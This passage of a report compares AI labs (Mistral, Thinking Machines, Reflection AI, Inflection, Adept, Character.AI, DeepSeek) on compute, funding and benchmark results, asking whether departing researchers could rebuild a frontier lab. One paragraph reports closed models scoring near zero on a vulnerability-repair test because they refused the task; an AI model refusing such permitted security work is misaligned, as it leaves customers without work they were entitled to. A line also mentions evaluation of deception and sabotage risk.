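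The money for this comes from investors and banks. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Mistral had raised at least $3.9 billion. This included €1.7 billion in September 2025, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and a March 2026 loan of $830 million from seven banks for data centers. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the loan would pay for about 22 megawatts. The full $3.9 billion would pay for about 100 megawatts, a tenth of the capacity of Anthropic's New Carlisle site. Anthropic spent more than twice that $3.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

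Mistral sells mainly to companies and governments that want control over the models they use, some of which want to run a model on their own machines. Medium 3 could run on as few as four GPUs, and so can Medium 3.5, a 128-billion-parameter model from April 2026, according to heise online's *Mistral AI*. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that even Large 4 comes in a compressed version for four recent Nvidia GPUs. Customers who leave the hardware to Mistral can choose whether it processes their data in Europe or the United States.

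Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask most often for "business continuity", because they worry about losing access to closed models. That happened in June 2026, when an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. A bank that has already downloaded a model can keep running it through such a suspension.

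Closed models also refuse some work that customers need. On a test of reproducing and then fixing a real software vulnerability, Large 4 scored 82 percent, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. Maier (2026) points out in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that such a result partly measures refusal policies and not skill. Still, a model that refuses is of little use to a security team that needs the vulnerability fixed.

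These customers would probably want an alternative more if the leading labs merged, because a single supervised body would then decide who could use the best models. A departing group wouldn't need to match the frontier to sell to them.

### Too few chips, or a different aim

Mistral may have aimed for the frontier and fallen short for lack of compute, or it may have decided that it could build a good business without frontier models.

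Mistral's leaders talk as if they want to compete at the top. Stock called Large 4 "a pivotal moment in the global AI race". Lample told Franzen that larger models were on the way, and he expects Large 4 to improve as the company expands its training capacity. When Mistral released the weights, it said that the gains from reinforcement learning showed no sign of leveling off. If so, a lab with more time or chips would have continued the reinforcement learning.

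How Mistral has used its resources gives some support to the other reading. It spent much of its May 2026 event on software for industrial engineering at companies such as Airbus and BMW, which doesn't require the world's best general model. It also keeps making models that fit on four GPUs. If most of the 18,000 chips in Essonne were running by the summer of 2026, Mistral used only about a fifth of them for its largest training run and presumably kept many of the others for customers.

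Compute can't fully explain Mistral's gap, because several Chinese labs have stronger open models and they also work with far fewer chips than the American leaders. Part of the gap must come from Mistral's methods, its data or its choice of what to work on. Its founders were excellent researchers, but they left before anyone at Meta had built a model as good as GPT-4, and they have had to work out most of what came later without a leading lab's unpublished results. The fifty researchers would start with more knowledge than Mistral's founders had.

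Mistral's shortage of compute seems to have preceded its choice of market. The company presented its first Large model as a rival to GPT-4 and kept the weights private, as the American labs did. It had released open models from the beginning, but it emphasized self-hosting more as those labs outspent it. Selling to customers who value control let Mistral earn money with a model below the frontier and borrow to buy more chips. It has still had to buy those chips from Nvidia, which has been free to sell them.

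## Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI: well-funded leavers and their first models

Mira Murati resigned as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024. In February 2025 she announced Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco company with about thirty staff, roughly two-thirds of them from OpenAI. Barret Zoph, who had led OpenAI's post-training (the work done on a model after pretraining), became chief technology officer. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since spent a few months at Anthropic, became chief scientist.

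Thinking Machines Lab is the closest recent parallel to the fifty researchers. Murati's group had worked at OpenAI while it was the leading lab, and knew how it had built GPT-4 and o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. They left without code, weights or chips, but were free to buy as much compute as they could afford.

### Two billion dollars before a product

Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, before releasing anything. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) calls this a record for a seed round, a startup's first large investment. At the rental prices assumed earlier, the money would have covered one to three training runs of Grok 4's size, with little or nothing left for staff and experiments.

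Nvidia, one of the investors, agreed to a much larger partnership on March 10, 2026. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) described it as a plan to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware, with a target of early 2027. The lab said Nvidia also made a "significant investment" but did not give the amount.

One gigawatt is about the size of Anthropic's New Carlisle site. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, building that much would cost nineteen times Thinking Machines' seed round. The companies didn't announce who would pay for or own the hardware, but the lab will presumably rent most of it from someone with far more money. Axios also mentions a reported multibillion-dollar deal with Google Cloud.

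The Vera Rubin systems will arrive too late to have helped with any of the models Thinking Machines released in 2026, so those models show what the group could do with a more ordinary amount of compute.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026, with open weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and it takes in text, images and audio. Thinking Machines Lab pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives the compute:

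6 × (4.1 × 10^10 active parameters) × (4.5 × 10^13 tokens) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about half of GPT-4's total and a forty-fifth of Grok 4's. It is close to the low end of the estimate for Mistral's Large 4. On rented H100s, the run would have cost $15 million to $31 million, less than 2 percent of the seed round.

The lab actually used Nvidia's GB300 chips. It hasn't said how many. If each averaged 10^15 operations a second, as in the estimate for Large 4, about 2,100 could have finished the pretraining in two months, drawing about 4 megawatts. The planned gigawatt would power a cluster about 250 times as large.

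Reinforcement learning added little to this total. Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at training tasks. If an average attempt was 30,000 tokens long, a guess based on the length of the model's benchmark outputs, the attempts and the training on them took about 3 × 10^23 operations. That is about as much as all of GPT-3's training but under 3 percent of Inkling's pretraining. Scores on reasoning tests rose throughout, but each equal gain took about twice as much training as the one before.

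Thinking Machines Lab wrote that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today", open or closed, and recommended it as a base for customers to fine-tune, or train further on their own data. The lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that it also evaluated the model for loss-of-control risks such as deception and sabotage, and found it "materially below frontier capabilities".

Inkling also trailed the best open models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the coding-agent test described in the last section, it scored 63.8 percent, against 82.7 percent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka warns that such comparisons mix different test setups and that small gaps are hard to interpret, but this gap is large. Inkling's size doesn't explain it, because the two models have almost the same number of active parameters. Z.ai had been training large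 language models for years, while Inkling was its lab's first major training run.

Inkling looks better when compared with what the founders left behind. In December 2024, three months after Murati resigned, OpenAI announced o3, then its strongest reasoning model. OpenAI reported 87.7 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Inkling scored 87.2 and 77.6 percent. By these two tests, the group had roughly matched the model its old lab was finishing when the founders left, nineteen months after OpenAI announced it.

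It is hard to tell how much their inside knowledge helped. DeepSeek published a working method for training reasoning models in January 2025, a month before Thinking Machines announced itself. By July 2026, several Chinese labs without a founding team from OpenAI had open models at least as good as Inkling. So although the case is good evidence that skilled leavers can rebuild the capability they left behind, it does little to show that only leavers could.

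### Training data from other labs' models

Thinking Machines relied partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download, in place of OpenAI's internal models. Before starting reinforcement learning, it trained Inkling on examples generated by these models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot. This is distillation in the loose sense. Thinking Machines says the step used a small fraction of the compute and was meant to get post-training started.

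The lab's formal documents give less detail than its announcement and don't mention the Chinese model that helped train the lab's own. The model card lists "synthetically generated or augmented" data without naming any model that produced it. European rules require a separate public summary of training content, with a space for the names of such models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) lists only "internal models and third party models" there. The lab used these models to generate, augment and evaluate examples.

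Inkling did somewhat better than Kimi K2.5 at coding, scoring 63.8 percent to Kimi's 51.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 54.3 to 50.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many fields, the two were level without tools, and Kimi was ahead with tools. So copying from Kimi didn't limit Inkling to Kimi's level, and reinforcement learning probably explains much of its coding lead.

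Thinking Machines also borrowed published designs. Inkling's mixture-of-experts design largely follows DeepSeek-V3's. A group leaving a merged lab could do the same as long as other companies keep publishing strong open models. If the merger or a later law stopped them from doing so, the group would most likely have to produce its first training examples with more human writers and weaker models.

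### From Inkling-Small to Inkling 2 Small

On July 30, two weeks after Inkling, the lab released Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. It beat the larger model on several reasoning and coding tests but had less factual knowledge. If the lab pretrained both models on the same number of tokens, pretraining Inkling-Small took less than a third of the compute used for Inkling.

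Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) credits several changes. Inkling-Small's training began later than Inkling's, so the team could adjust the pretraining data mix and training recipe after seeing how Inkling turned out. The smaller model then learned partly from the larger one through on-policy distillation, in which the smaller model writes its own answers and training moves its word choices toward those the larger model would have made. Two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding followed. A preview scored 77.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified before those two weeks, and the finished model scored above 80 percent.

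A bigger improvement came on November 5 with Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The table gives the three models' scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite score from Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis switched to a harder version of the index in between, so Inkling-Small has two very different scores. The older scores come from The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* and the newer ones from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

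| | Inkling | Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in 2026 | July 15 | July 30 | November 5 |
| Total parameters | 975 billion | 276 billion | 594 billion |
| Active parameters | 41 billion | 12 billion | 17 billion |
| Index score, older version | 41 | 40 | – |
| Index score, version 5 | – | 13 | 31 |
| Output tokens per task, version 5 | – | about 37,000 | about 150,000 |
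| Price per task, version 5 | – | $0.20 | $1.18 |

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the rapid 18-point rise in fourteen weeks to improvements at every stage of training, including more efficient pretraining and a single large reinforcement learning run that covered hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. For many of these tasks, an AI grader assessed the model's approach as well as whether its code passed the tests.

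Part of the gain, however, comes from longer outputs. The model uses about four times as many output tokens per task as Inkling-Small, and more active parameters for each token. At two operations per active parameter per token, generating the output for one task takes about 5.1 × 10^15 operations, nearly six times the 0.9 × 10^15 for Inkling-Small. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its medium setting gets a similar index score with about 31,000 tokens, a fifth as many as the newer model, but costs more than eight times as much per task because Anthropic charges far more per token.

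Without a score for Inkling 2 Small at its predecessor's token budget, nobody outside the lab can tell how much of the 18-point gain came from better training and how much from longer answers. The difference matters to a lab short of chips because longer answers take more compute, both in serving customers and in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write out each attempt.

The improvement was also uneven. The model's score rose from 5 to 25 percent on FrontierCode 2.0 and from 5 to 46 percent on AutomationBench, a test of agents, but its accuracy on factual questions rose only from 32 to 34 percent. It made far fewer false statements, mainly because it declined to answer more often. Factual knowledge probably depends more on model size and pretraining, so it may be the hardest part of a frontier model for a small lab to reproduce.

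Even in coding, the results depend on the test. The lab reports that Inkling 2 Small scored 72.1 percent on DeepSWE 1.1, ten points more than Mistral reported for Large 4. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured 13 percent for Inkling 2 Small, while Mistral reported 41 percent for Large 4.

In one of the lab's own tests, models had ten hours to write faster code for graphics chips across 69 tasks. Inkling 2 Small solved 54 on average, compared with 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Opus 5.5. This matters for the fifty researchers because faster chip code lets a small cluster do more work. Sixteen weeks after its first release, then, the group had its own model that could do some of the engineering it had once relied on OpenAI's models and staff for.

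On November 20, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, a model small enough to run on a laptop. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model runs its middle layers three times for each token, which lets it reason more without being larger. It scored 48.2 percent on DeepSWE 1.1.

### Reflection AI and Beam

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind and founded Reflection AI in New York in March 2024. Laskin had worked on Gemini, Google's main family of models, and Antonoglou on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Both specialized in reinforcement learning and planned to apply it to coding agents. By March 2025 they had raised $130 million.

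Reinforcement learning improves an existing model, so any group that specializes in it needs one to start from, and Reflection hadn't pretrained its own. Antonoglou told Turing Post, an AI newsletter, that for frontier work "you need an extremely powerful base model to post-train". He had found Llama 4, Meta's open-weight model of 2025, too weak. The strongest open models were Chinese, and Reflection decided to build an American one.

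In October 2025 Reflection AI raised another $2 billion for this. It said at the time that it had already built a platform for training large mixture-of-experts models "at frontier scale", with a team that included people who had worked on Gemini and ChatGPT. It took another year to release a model. Laskin put the company's valuation at $25 billion in April 2026, and in May the company agreed to supply models to the U.S. Departments of Energy and War, although it had not yet released any to the public.

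Reflection got most of its compute late. In June 2026, it signed a $6.3 billion deal with SpaceX for GB300 chips at Colossus 2, and in July it signed a $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius, according to Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*. The two deals total less than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

Reflection previewed its first model, Beam, on October 5 and released the weights on October 16. It also published its post-training recipes (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). Beam has 501 billion parameters. In Reflection's own tests, it performs about as well as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in July and replaced in August.

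Reflection's main argument for Beam is that it needs fewer tokens to finish a task. The company says intensive reinforcement learning made the model three to four times as efficient as other Western open models. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, notes that Beam still falls short of the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by the companies' published scores. In Mistral's chart of DeepSWE results, Beam was well behind Large 4. Thinking Machines made the opposite trade with Inkling 2 Small, accepting much longer answers in return for higher scores.

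Reflection may want people to judge it by a larger version of Beam, which is due in early 2027 according to a report in The Information cited by the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch had expected Reflection's release to come later than it did, partly because the Colossus 2 chips only became available in June and a frontier-sized model takes more than one quarter to pretrain and post-train. The timing suggests Reflection either started training Beam on other chips or kept its training well below frontier size. FutureSearch gives the company a 5 percent chance of taking the lead among open models.

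### Why the first models took so long

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, seventeen months after announcing itself and nearly twenty-two months after Murati left OpenAI. Reflection released its first model thirty-one months after its founding and twelve months after announcing its plan for open models. In 2023, Mistral had released its first model within five months of its founding, and xAI within eight.

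The final training run accounts for little of the delay. Pretraining Inkling would have taken about two months on a cluster Thinking Machines could easily afford. But it only began collecting data for model development in 2025, according to its *Training Data Documentation*. It also had to build training software and thousands of practice tasks, and it spent part of its first year on Tinker, a service for fine-tuning other companies' open models. Reflection lost more than a year pursuing its original plan.

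In 2023, a new lab could impress people with a small model that answered questions well. By 2026, customers expected a model that could work through long coding tasks. Training one requires practice environments, graders and systems for running millions of attempts.

Progress was much quicker once that machinery existed. Thinking Machines released four models in a little over four months, and Inkling-Small nearly matched the first model with a fraction of its active parameters. The fifty researchers would probably also make little visible progress for a year or more, then improve rapidly. Their investors would need to be willing to fund them through the slow period.

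### Keeping the founders

Before Inkling was ready, Thinking Machines lost at least three of its co-founders to larger labs. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. That summer, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta offered him a package worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, a description Meta disputed. In January 2026, Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI, along with Sam Schoenholz, another former OpenAI researcher.

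Pay and compute may not have decided all of these moves. Thinking Machines said it had parted ways with Zoph, and accounts of the reasons differ. But OpenAI had far more compute, with capacity equal to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, while Inkling needed perhaps 2,000 newer chips for two months. A researcher could test ideas at large scale at OpenAI immediately, whereas Thinking Machines could at best promise a gigawatt for the following year.

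Soumith Chintala replaced Zoph as Thinking Machines' chief technology officer. While at Meta, he had co-created PyTorch, the software in which most labs write their models. Inkling came out six months after he took over. The departures may have delayed it or made it worse, but outsiders can't measure that. At Reflection, both founders were still in charge when Beam came out.

Meta and OpenAI were bidding for the same few hundred people. A merged lab would have less reason to offer leavers so much money to come back, but its advantage in compute would be even larger. A departing group might therefore find it easier to match the merged lab's salaries than to keep researchers who want its compute.

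## Inflection, Adept and Character.AI: spinouts absorbed by larger companies

Between March and August 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the founders of a young AI lab and licensed its technology. The labs stayed in business under new management, but none kept trying to build frontier models. Each lab's founders left together, with a payment that compensated investors, whereas Thinking Machines later lost its founders a few at a time.

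| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' former labs | DeepMind | Google and OpenAI | Google |
| Money raised | $1.525 billion | over $415 million | about $190 million |
| Best model of its own | Inflection-2.5 | Fuyu-Heavy | Kaiju |
| Hired by | Microsoft, March 2024 | Amazon, June 2024 | Google, August 2024 |
| Staff who moved | nearly all | most | about 30 of 130 |
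| Reported payment | about $650 million | not announced | about $2.7 billion |

### Inflection's models and its cluster

Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan founded Inflection in March 2022 with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, and Simonyan had been a leading researcher there and co-authored the Chinchilla study. In May 2023 Inflection released Pi, a free chatbot with a warm conversational manner.

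The following month Inflection raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Inflection AI (2023) said it was building the largest AI cluster in the world, with 22,000 H100s. Suleyman said the cluster would have about three times the power used to train OpenAI's then-current model, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*.

Inflection's planned cluster of 22,000 H100s was large enough for a serious attempt at the frontier. Running at 30 percent of full speed, it could have repeated GPT-4's training in about five weeks. It was similar in size to what Anthropic could afford to rent that year. It is unclear how many of Inflection's chips were running by early 2024.

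Inflection trained Inflection-2, released in November 2023, on 5,000 H100s using about 10^25 operations, according to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2*. At the 2023 rental prices assumed earlier, the run would have cost $19 million to $37 million, at most 2.5 percent of the money the company had raised.

Inflection AI released Inflection-2.5 on March 7, 2024. The company's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) reports that the model reached more than 94 percent of GPT-4's average performance on a range of tests with 40 percent of GPT-4's training compute. Inflection-1, the company's first model, had reached about 72 percent with 4 percent of the compute.

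Inflection was less efficient than these figures suggest. Ten times the compute, and whatever the team had learned in between, raised its average from 72 to 94 percent of GPT-4's. If further compute had added points at the same rate, a run with all of GPT-4's compute would have scored about 103 percent, roughly a tie. Inflection was therefore getting about as much from its compute as OpenAI had in 2022. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so Inflection's 40 percent figure also depends on an estimate.

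Still, Inflection had nearly matched the best model of 2023 within two years of its founding. Twelve days after the release, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan.

### Why Inflection gave up

Inflection AI announced the change in *The new Inflection* (2024), saying that businesses had been asking for its model and fine-tuning tools and that it would now concentrate on them. It didn't mention costs.

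Gary Rivlin, a reporter who followed Inflection for a book, gives a more convincing explanation. In *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond*, he writes that by early 2024 the founders realized they needed another $2 billion for the next twelve months alone, and might need $4 billion or $6 billion after that. Microsoft, Google and Meta could pay such sums from their reserves, while Inflection had to find new investors each time.

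Pi couldn't bring in that much money. Its six million monthly users paid nothing. If they had all paid $20 a month, the usual price of a chatbot subscription, Inflection would have taken in $1.44 billion a year, or $72 million if only one in twenty had paid.

Pi's audience also wasn't growing much. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), compared UK visits to 14 chatbot sites in early 2024 and found that Pi ranked tenth, with a flat share while many rivals grew (*Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, 2024). Microsoft told the CMA that Pi had too few users for subscriptions to fund Inflection's model development. Microsoft had an interest in making Inflection look like a weak competitor, but the visit figures support its argument.

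In Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), Sean White, who replaced Suleyman as chief executive, described the decision as a matter of purpose. He called the pursuit of AGI a distraction and said Inflection would keep making models but would not join a race to build systems with 500,000 or a million GPUs. By then the company had lost the team that might have entered that race.

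### What Microsoft paid for

Microsoft hired nearly everyone at Inflection, took a non-exclusive license to its technology and acquired compute clusters. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. Some of the people it hired agreed to help Inflection's new staff during a transition period.

Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft said it had to pay to compensate investors in full and prevent lawsuits accusing the new hires of stealing trade secrets. Microsoft denied choosing this structure to avoid antitrust regulators. It told the CMA that the license let the new hires use their know-how without the risk of litigation.

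The fifty researchers would probably have no such license when they left. They could use their general skills anywhere, but the consolidated entity might sue if they copied its unpublished methods too closely.

The CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger even though Microsoft hadn't bought the company. It reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly without people to develop it, so a team with the know-how can count as a business by itself. It let the deal stand because it didn't consider Inflection a strong competitor.

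Inflection's remaining business was in the opposite position to the fifty researchers. It kept its code and weights but lost the people who had made them. It hasn't produced a frontier model since. White told Tech Brew that training large models depends on "knowledge passed down to get these large models to converge", meaning to learn stably. The comparison is imperfect because the new management wasn't trying to reach the frontier and no longer had the same access to compute.

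### Adept and Character.AI on the cost of training

David Luan, who had worked at OpenAI and Google, started Adept in 2022 with several colleagues. Two of them, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, but both left Adept within a year. Adept aimed to build agents that operate ordinary software on a user's computer.

Adept published some small models, including Persimmon-8B and Fuyu, as AI Engineer notes, but kept its best one private. In January 2024 it claimed that this model, Fuyu-Heavy, was the world's third most capable at handling images and text together, behind versions of GPT-4 and Gemini that it described as ten to twenty times larger.

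Adept struggled to bring a product to market, according to TechCrunch's *Amazon hires founders away from AI startup Adept* (2024). When the Amazon deal became public, Adept said its original plan "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models" (quoted in GeekWire). It said it would now build agents with the models it already had.

Amazon hired Luan and four other Adept founders, and about 20 employees stayed at the startup, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). Adept had already explored a sale to several companies, including Meta, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

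Character.AI's product, by contrast, was very popular but earned little. Noam Shazeer, another author of the transformer paper, and Daniel De Freitas had built a chatbot at Google that the company declined to release. They left in 2021 and made a site where people talk to invented characters. In February 2024 it had 5 to 10 percent of the UK visits the CMA counted, more than Pi or Microsoft's Copilot.

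Character.AI was good at saving compute. In June 2024 it said it had cut the cost of serving its users at least 33-fold since late 2022. Its own models, named Kaiju, had up to 110 billion parameters, but it tuned them for entertaining conversation, so they are hard to compare with GPT-4.

When Google hired its founders that August, Character.AI said it had originally needed to pretrain its own models, but many good ones were now available from others. It would rely more on those and focus on post-training and the product. Dominic Perella, its interim chief executive, told the Financial Times two months later that frontier training had become "insanely expensive" and was extremely difficult to finance even for a very well-funded startup.

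### Compute, revenue or a willing buyer

None of the three companies said it had been unable to get chips. Inflection's planned cluster was large for its time, and Character.AI's efficiency left it with more compute per user than most startups had. They were short of compute only in that their next models would need far more.

The problem was paying for those models, as Adept and Character.AI both said fairly directly. Inflection did not say this in its statement, but the founders' $2 billion estimate and Pi's lack of revenue make it the most likely explanation there too. A final run cost Inflection tens of millions of dollars, which it could easily afford, but renting 22,000 H100s for a year, at the same prices as before, would have cost between $390 million and $770 million, and the next cluster would have been larger. Anthropic faced the same rising costs but had backing from Amazon and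 Google and businesses paying for its models.

The buyer's interest in the people mattered most in the Character.AI deal. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, about fourteen times what the startup had raised, for a license it didn't need to run Gemini and a team led by one of the inventors of the transformer. With that much new investment, Character.AI could have continued training its own models for years. Adept, by contrast, was already looking for a buyer when Amazon hired its team.

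Inflection falls somewhere in between. Microsoft wanted Suleyman and Simonyan to run its consumer AI products, including Copilot (Microsoft, 2024), and it had far more compute than they could hope to buy. They might have been able to raise another round. But *Microsoft-backed Inflection Arranges Unusual Payout for Startup's Investors* (Mascarenhas and Holmes) reports that Inflection's investors learned they would get back more than they had invested. Founders who can repay their investors and continue similar work on a much larger budget have little reason to spend another year raising money.

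### The people and companies since 2024

Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in 2026, according to The Verge's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*. His group previewed MAI-1-preview, its first large model trained entirely in-house, in August 2025. Microsoft said it trained the model on about 15,000 H100s. The model entered the Chatbot Arena rankings in 13th place, well behind the leaders.

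Former Inflection staff therefore spent seventeen months at a much richer employer without reaching the frontier, but this wasn't a fair test of what they could do. Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that until late 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI independently. At that time he was hiring a new team to work on superintelligence.

Inflection capped free use of Pi in August 2024 to reduce its GPU use (Axios, *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot*, 2024). The company bought two small software companies and sold models that customers could run on their own machines. More recently, it has turned back toward personal AI for everyday life, which is close to Pi's original purpose.

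Luan led a new Amazon lab in San Francisco that released Nova Act, a model for operating web browsers, in March 2025. Adept has had little public presence since the deal. Google made Shazeer a technical lead of Gemini. Character.AI gave up on AGI and now builds on open-weight models.

### The labs that people remember

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers from the leading labs founded at least six well-known companies to train large language models: Anthropic, Character.AI, Inflection, Adept, Mistral and xAI. Two of these six reached the frontier. Counting only the three still training large models in 2026, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, would raise the share to two out of three, because it leaves out the three labs that were absorbed. Including Reka AI and Essential AI, which come from the same period and the same circle of researchers, would lower it to two out of eight. None of these counts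 includes groups that never raised enough money to start.

The absorbed labs weren't obviously worse at research than Mistral, which stayed independent. Founders of Mistral, Inflection and Adept co-wrote the Chinchilla study, so all three companies began with people who understood how to use training compute well. On the academic test where GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, Inflection reported 85.5 percent for Inflection-2.5, ten days after Mistral reported 81.2 percent for Mistral Large. Inflection had also raised more money than Mistral.

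Mistral's spending was much closer to what its customers and investors would pay for. Looking only at survivors therefore exaggerates a departing group's chances of survival more than its chances of training one good model. The fifty researchers might well get as far as Inflection did with Inflection-2.5, and then find nobody to pay for the next model.

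## DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax: competing with about a tenth of the compute

Inflection's founders thought they needed $2 billion to keep competing for one more year. Several Chinese labs have kept going on much less. MiniMax, in Shanghai, spent about $180 million on compute in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai, a Beijing lab also known as Zhipu, spent about $192 million in the first six months, according to figures that Epoch AI took from the two companies' listing documents.

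Epoch AI found in April 2026 that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The accounts cover different periods, but extending the two labs' spending rates to a full year gives the same result. MiniMax would have spent $240 million and Z.ai $384 million, or $624 million together. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on research, training and serving, eleven times as much. Z.ai alone had about an eighteenth of Anthropic's budget, and MiniMax about a twenty-eighth. The true gap was probably a little smaller, because both labs' spending was likely growing during the year.

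DeepSeek and Moonshot haven't published accounts like these. DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Moonshot, founded in Beijing in 2023, makes the Kimi models.

These labs show what able researchers can do when they can't buy all the chips they want. None of them started with a team that had just left a frontier lab, so they had to do without a leading lab's unpublished methods.

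### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. Both are old by now, but DeepSeek explained in unusual detail how it made them, and other labs, including Thinking Machines, have built on the designs.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on combining such models, describes how most of V3's layers are divided into 256 small "experts", with a router picking 8 of them for each token. Each token therefore uses 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. A model that used all 671 billion for every token would need about eighteen times as much compute to process the same text. It would also be a better model, so V3's real saving is less than eighteenfold.

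In this design, the router tends to favor a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Labs previously added a penalty for uneven use, which made the model slightly worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a gentler fix that slightly lowers an expert's score when it is overloaded and raises it when it is underused. This adjustment affects which experts the router picks, but not how much their output counts.

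V3 also needs less memory when it generates text. For every token already in the conversation, a transformer stores numbers called keys and values, which it uses to produce each new token. In a long conversation, these fill the chip's memory and limit how many users it can serve. V3 stores a compressed version, which takes 576 numbers per token in each layer, while the standard design with V3's dimensions would need 32,768. The compression matters little in pretraining, but it helps a great deal in serving users and in reinforcement learning, where the model writes millions of long answers.

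DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, while most labs were still using 16 bits. Nvidia's chips can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, and the numbers take half the space. Rounding errors can build up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek scaled small blocks of numbers separately and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with the first American export rules. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This especially slows mixture-of-experts models, whose experts are spread across many chips. DeepSeek's engineers avoided most of the delay by writing software that moves data while the chips are calculating.

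The usual rule gives V3's training compute:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10 active parameters) × (1.48 × 10^13 tokens) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute, less than a third of Inkling's and about 1/150 of Grok 4's. It reported that V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best closed models of 2024.

DeepSeek reports that pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or a little under two months. Each chip therefore averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, 35 percent of its full speed at 16-bit precision. This is at the top of the range that Denain and Wu consider normal. The low-precision arithmetic and clever software seem to have let a cluster with slow connections run about as well as a very good ordinary one, but they didn't make the chips extraordinarily fast.

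### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours of the full training by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. When R1 made the company famous in January 2025, many people took this figure as the cost of catching up with OpenAI, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

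The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of developing an earlier R1-type model, whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. A group that wanted to own the cluster would have needed far more money at the start, about $61 million for 2,048 chips at $30,000 each.

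If V3's $5.6 million final run took 10 to 23 percent of development compute, as final runs did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the compute cost between $24 million and $56 million in total. This estimate is loose because a lab's experiments usually serve several models. It is still a better guide than $5.6 million to what a new group would have to spend, though people who already knew which experiments would fail could spend less.

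### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

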